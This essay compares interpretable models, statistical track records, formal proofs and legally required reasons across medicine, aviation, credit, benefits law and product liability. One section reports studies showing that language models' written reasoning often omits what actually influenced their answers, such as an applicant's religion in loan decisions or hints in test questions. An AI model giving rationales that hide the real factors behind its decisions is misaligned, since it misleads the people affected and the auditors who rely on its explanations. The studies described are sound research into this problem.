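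Rudin suggests that these results occur because a limited set of data usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely one of them is simple. This is plausible when the data consist of a few dozen meaningful facts, such as age and debt. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images. She and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with those in training pictures, about as accurately as the black boxes they started from. People can see which comparisons mattered, but they still can't derive "this is a sparrow" from written premises.

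Deriving a prediction from the three rules can also do little to justify keeping someone in jail. A 19-year-old man can follow every step from his age and sex to "predict arrest" and still object to being held for what other young men did. But he at least knows which rule to challenge, while a defendant assessed by COMPAS does not.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". His reason was that doctors' theories about why a treatment works are often less reliable than trials of whether it works. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial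 early because people at high risk of lung cancer were getting it more often when they took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. In both cases doctors had a plausible explanation for a treatment that harmed patients.

A neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying gave those with asthma a lower risk than the others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the hospital records because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

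London replied that the network had correctly predicted the risk under normal treatment, and that hospitals should use it only for that. He was right about what the network had learned, but testing it on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the danger, because its predictions for those records were accurate. Finding the danger required either reading a model or running a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions. London does call for such trials, but reading the model was quicker, and it was safer because a trial might have revealed the problem only after some patients had gone home.

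A comparison of accuracy also leaves out the doctor's ability to catch a model's errors. Suppose a black box is right about 92 patients in 100 and a readable model is right about 90. If doctors catch and correct half of the readable model's errors and none of the black box's, the readable model leads to 95 correct decisions, provided that doctors don't also overrule it when it is right. Hospitals would have to measure whether this happens, so London's method could support Rudin's models.

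### Reliability as a reason for trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a track record can be enough. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the system usually produces trustworthy results. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the system's answers against known solutions and experiments, testing whether small changes in the model alter those answers, looking at the system's past successes and failures, and asking experts.

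They object that people often explain a black box with a second program, and then need a reason to trust that program too. This is a good objection to the coloured maps that show which part of an X-ray a network used. Rudin similarly complains that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. But the objection doesn't apply to her own proposal, because the three rules are the model and need no second program to explain them.

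Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable system can become unreliable. They imagine a system that has learned to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the system may keep recommending surgery that those patients no longer need. Doctors may not notice, because after an operation it is hard to tell that a tumour would never have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues add that a system recommending chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth.

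Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result does not determine what to do. Suppose a system correctly identifies a premature baby's raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to be safe, so a more accurate system wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

A track record is therefore the right support for a belief about a tumour or an infection, where no written rule gives the answer. A pension office, by contrast, has to apply the law that defines who qualifies. Credit and bail decisions have something in common with both. The lender or judge relies on a prediction, which only a track record can support, but the person affected has a strong claim to know what the prediction was based on.

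### Why a model's written reasoning is not a derivation

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought often looks like a derivation. In a derivation, the conclusion depends only on the stated premises and rules. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a similar condition, that information should pass from the question to the answer only through the written reasoning. If the question can also influence the answer directly, the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

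Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on loans, hiring and university admissions. For the loan test, they invented 2,500 applications and made two versions of each that differed only in one detail, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They compared the model's decisions on the two versions and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the difference.

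Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decisions on a pair of applications differed, it cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one application because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. A rule about debt would have given both applications the same result, because their figures were the same.

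The 12.4% probably exaggerates the problem. The published significance test implies that the decision differed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of those differences may have been random, in which case it was correct for the model's reasoning not to mention religion. The net effect was about 93 extra approvals, and the reasoning mentioned religion in about 43 pairs. Even if all 43 were among the 93, the reasoning left out religion in more than half of the cases where religion changed the decision.

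The researchers used language models to write the variations and judge the reasoning, so some errors are likely. They stress that a shift in decisions is not always unfair. Newer models may disclose more, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other six models in the study.

Models vary widely in how often their written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Across 12 models with public weights, the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are normally all a refused customer would see.

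*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't solve the problem without it. Loan decisions rarely meet that condition, because a model can approve or reject an application without writing out any reasoning. A lender that wants a real derivation can have the model extract the income and debt from the documents, then have an ordinary program apply the lending rule. The customer can then check the figures and the rule.

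### What the main rules accept as evidence

Regulators have not chosen between derivations and records. They ask for different evidence depending on the decision:

| Rule | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Aircraft software | Tests and reviews, with proof allowed in place of some of them |
| EASA's proposals on AI | Machine learning in aviation | Statistics, supported by analysis |
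| EU data protection law | Automated decisions about people | Reasons |
| US Regulation B | Refused credit | Reasons |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Statistics, records and, for some decisions, reasons |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury and damage from products | Any evidence of a defect and of the harm it caused |

None of these requires a mathematical proof. Security certification comes closer. At the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, developers must write a formal specification and prove that the design corresponds to it. But they need to reach that level only if a customer or regulator demands it.

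### Proof in aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software in airliners. It grades software by the worst consequence of a failure. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets the top grade and must meet 71 objectives. Engineers have to show, for example, that the code meets each requirement and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets engineers meet some of these objectives by proof instead of tests or reviews. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the engineers must justify every assumption. They still need some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had replaced some tests of small program units with proofs before the supplement appeared.

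In principle, engineers could use DO-333 to submit a proof about a neural network, such as the ones about the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The soundness condition would be a serious obstacle, because the tool used for those proofs could not guarantee soundness and most of its successors have also given faulty answers. Another obstacle is that DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements. They can do this for the code that multiplies the weights, but not for the value of an individual weight, such as 0.37.

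### Neural networks in aircraft, trains and machines

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. EASA had described much of the approach, which it called "learning assurance", in a guidance paper the year before. An applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, and estimates how well the test results will carry over to new inputs. The applicant also has to show that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output, and formal methods can help show this.

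Most of this evidence is statistical, and even 10,000 test images without an error would fall far short of showing that a network meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures. A designer using the network for a critical task therefore needs something else to catch its errors, such as a pilot, a second sensor or a safety monitor that has been proved correct.

Railway and industrial standards were written mainly for conventional software. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50128, the European railway standard, both listed "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at the higher safety levels. This entry concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults while running, though people sometimes read it as a ban on neural networks. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, is still written for software that people specify, write and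 review, so a supplier with a trained network has to build much of the safety argument without help from the standard.

A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests sorting AI components into three classes:

1. Existing safety standards are enough to assess the component.
2. Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up for the gap.
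3. No known combination of methods is enough.

A small network with a few numerical inputs might belong in the second class, especially if a simple proved device limits what it can do. A large network that alone decides whether the track is clear could belong in the third. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, so a supplier can't get a certificate for following it.

### Reasons for a refused phone contract

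An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law entitles people to in such decisions. The dispute led to a major European ruling on automated decisions.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, briefly and in terms the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's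 interest in an explanation.

A complete derivation could therefore fail to meet the duty if it were too long for the customer to read. The word "actually" means the reasons must also be true.

The Court suggested that a company could tell customers how different data would have changed the result, for example "with €1,000 less debt, you would have passed". Rudin doubts that this is enough for high-stakes decisions. Several changes might each have been sufficient, and the smallest on paper may not be the easiest for that customer to make. An auditor can check such a statement by changing the debt and running the system again, which is one big advantage over a language model's written reasoning. But the statement doesn't show how other facts affect the result.

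### Reasons for a refused loan

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

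With a simple points system, the lender can work out the reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 (all figures are invented):

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 21 | 6 |
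| Total | 40 | 61 | 21 |

The main reason is a short time in the current job, followed by existing debt. Anyone with the table can repeat the calculation.

In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. If a network refuses only applicants who have both a new job and high debt, changing either factor would reverse the refusal, so each seems to explain all of it. Lenders can use statistical methods to divide the responsibility between the factors, but the methods may disagree. The regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender that can't identify the main reasons for a refusal should not use the model. This gives lenders a practical motive to follow Rudin's advice, whatever they think of her argument.

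### Statistics and the postponed AI Act

The religious preference that Arcuschin and colleagues found appeared only across thousands of applications. The reasons given for individual decisions would not have revealed it, because each was a believable explanation about debt. Someone who wants to know whether a lender treats groups differently needs statistics, even if every customer has received a reason.

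The EU's AI Act relies heavily on this kind of evidence. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Providers must examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. They must also design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act sets no general accuracy threshold and doesn't require formal verification.

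Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions about them and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers only high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before the postponed rules take effect. Data protection law already applies, so the Austrian ruling is more useful to a refused customer for now.

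### French family benefits as a program

Some public decisions need no prediction, because the law sets out a calculation. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for such laws. Its designers worked with lawyers and found that every statute they examined, French or American, stated a general rule and then exceptions. Catala programs have the same structure, so a lawyer can compare each piece of code with the passage of law it came from.

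Suppose a household with at least two children receives €150 a month. Overseas households receive €180 instead, and parents who share custody receive €75. (The amounts and rules are invented, although French family benefits do differ overseas.) Catala treats this as

⟨ overseas: 180, shared custody: 75 | two or more children: 150 ⟩

and works out the benefit as follows:

1. It checks both exceptions.
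2. If exactly one applies, the program uses that amount.
3. If neither applies, it checks the general rule. A household with two children gets €150, and for a household with one child the rule gives no amount.
4. If both exceptions apply, the program stops and shows where the two conflicting rules are.

Parents who live overseas and share custody meet both exceptions. An ordinary program would probably apply whichever rule the programmer happened to put first, and the conflict might go unnoticed. Catala forces someone to ask what the law is meant to do. That person should be a lawyer or a legislator, because which exception should take priority can't be settled by logic.

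While writing out the French family benefits in about 1,500 lines of Catala, the designers found a bug in the official implementation. This is good evidence that official benefits software can depart from the law unnoticed. It is weaker evidence for Catala itself, since programmers who carefully rewrote the rules in any language might have found the same bug. But Catala also pairs its code with the text of the law, which makes it easier to show which of two programs is wrong. An official who tried to write Robodebt's averaging this way would have found no passage in the benefits law to pair with it.

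The designers also proved that the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines, and while writing it they discovered that the theorem they first planned to prove was false. The proof covers a simplified version of the language. The working compiler does that step with about 100 lines of separate code, which the designers compared with the proved version by eye.

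A conflict between two benefit rules usually goes unnoticed until a family that meets the conditions of both rules applies. A solver could search for such families in advance, but benefits law often refers to lists, such as the children in a household, and these make the search harder. *DueList* (2026) develops a way for solvers to reason about lists and tests it on calculations from Catala programs, including those for French family benefits, housing benefits and inheritance law. The researchers had to select and translate these calculations by hand, so agencies can't yet simply run the tool on a whole statute.

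French constitutional law gives agencies a further reason to use explicit rules. In 2018 the Constitutional Council held that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The agency must also be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated the person. A Catala program can meet that standard for the calculation, but someone still has to establish the facts from evidence, such as whether two parents share custody.

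### When a product injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

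Neither a proof nor a good record is a complete defence. Suppose an insulin pump with a proved dose limit injures a patient because one unit of insulin lowers her blood sugar by 4 millimoles per litre, when the proof was based on a drop of at most 3. A court would ask whether patients were entitled to expect a pump that allowed for people like her. The maker could show that the pump had treated a million others safely, but her claim is about whether it was safe for her.

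Claimants often can't explain what went wrong inside a complex system. If a court orders a maker to disclose relevant evidence and the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. With a proof and complete logs, it could show that the software never exceeded the limit, which would be much harder with only an average error rate.

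The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not compensate someone merely for being refused a loan or a pension, so that person has to rely on the right to be given reasons and on ordinary appeals.

The written assumptions behind a proof can also help the claimant. If the pump's safety file includes the assumption "each unit lowers blood sugar by at most 3", her lawyers know which measurement to ask for and can ask what evidence the maker had for choosing 3.
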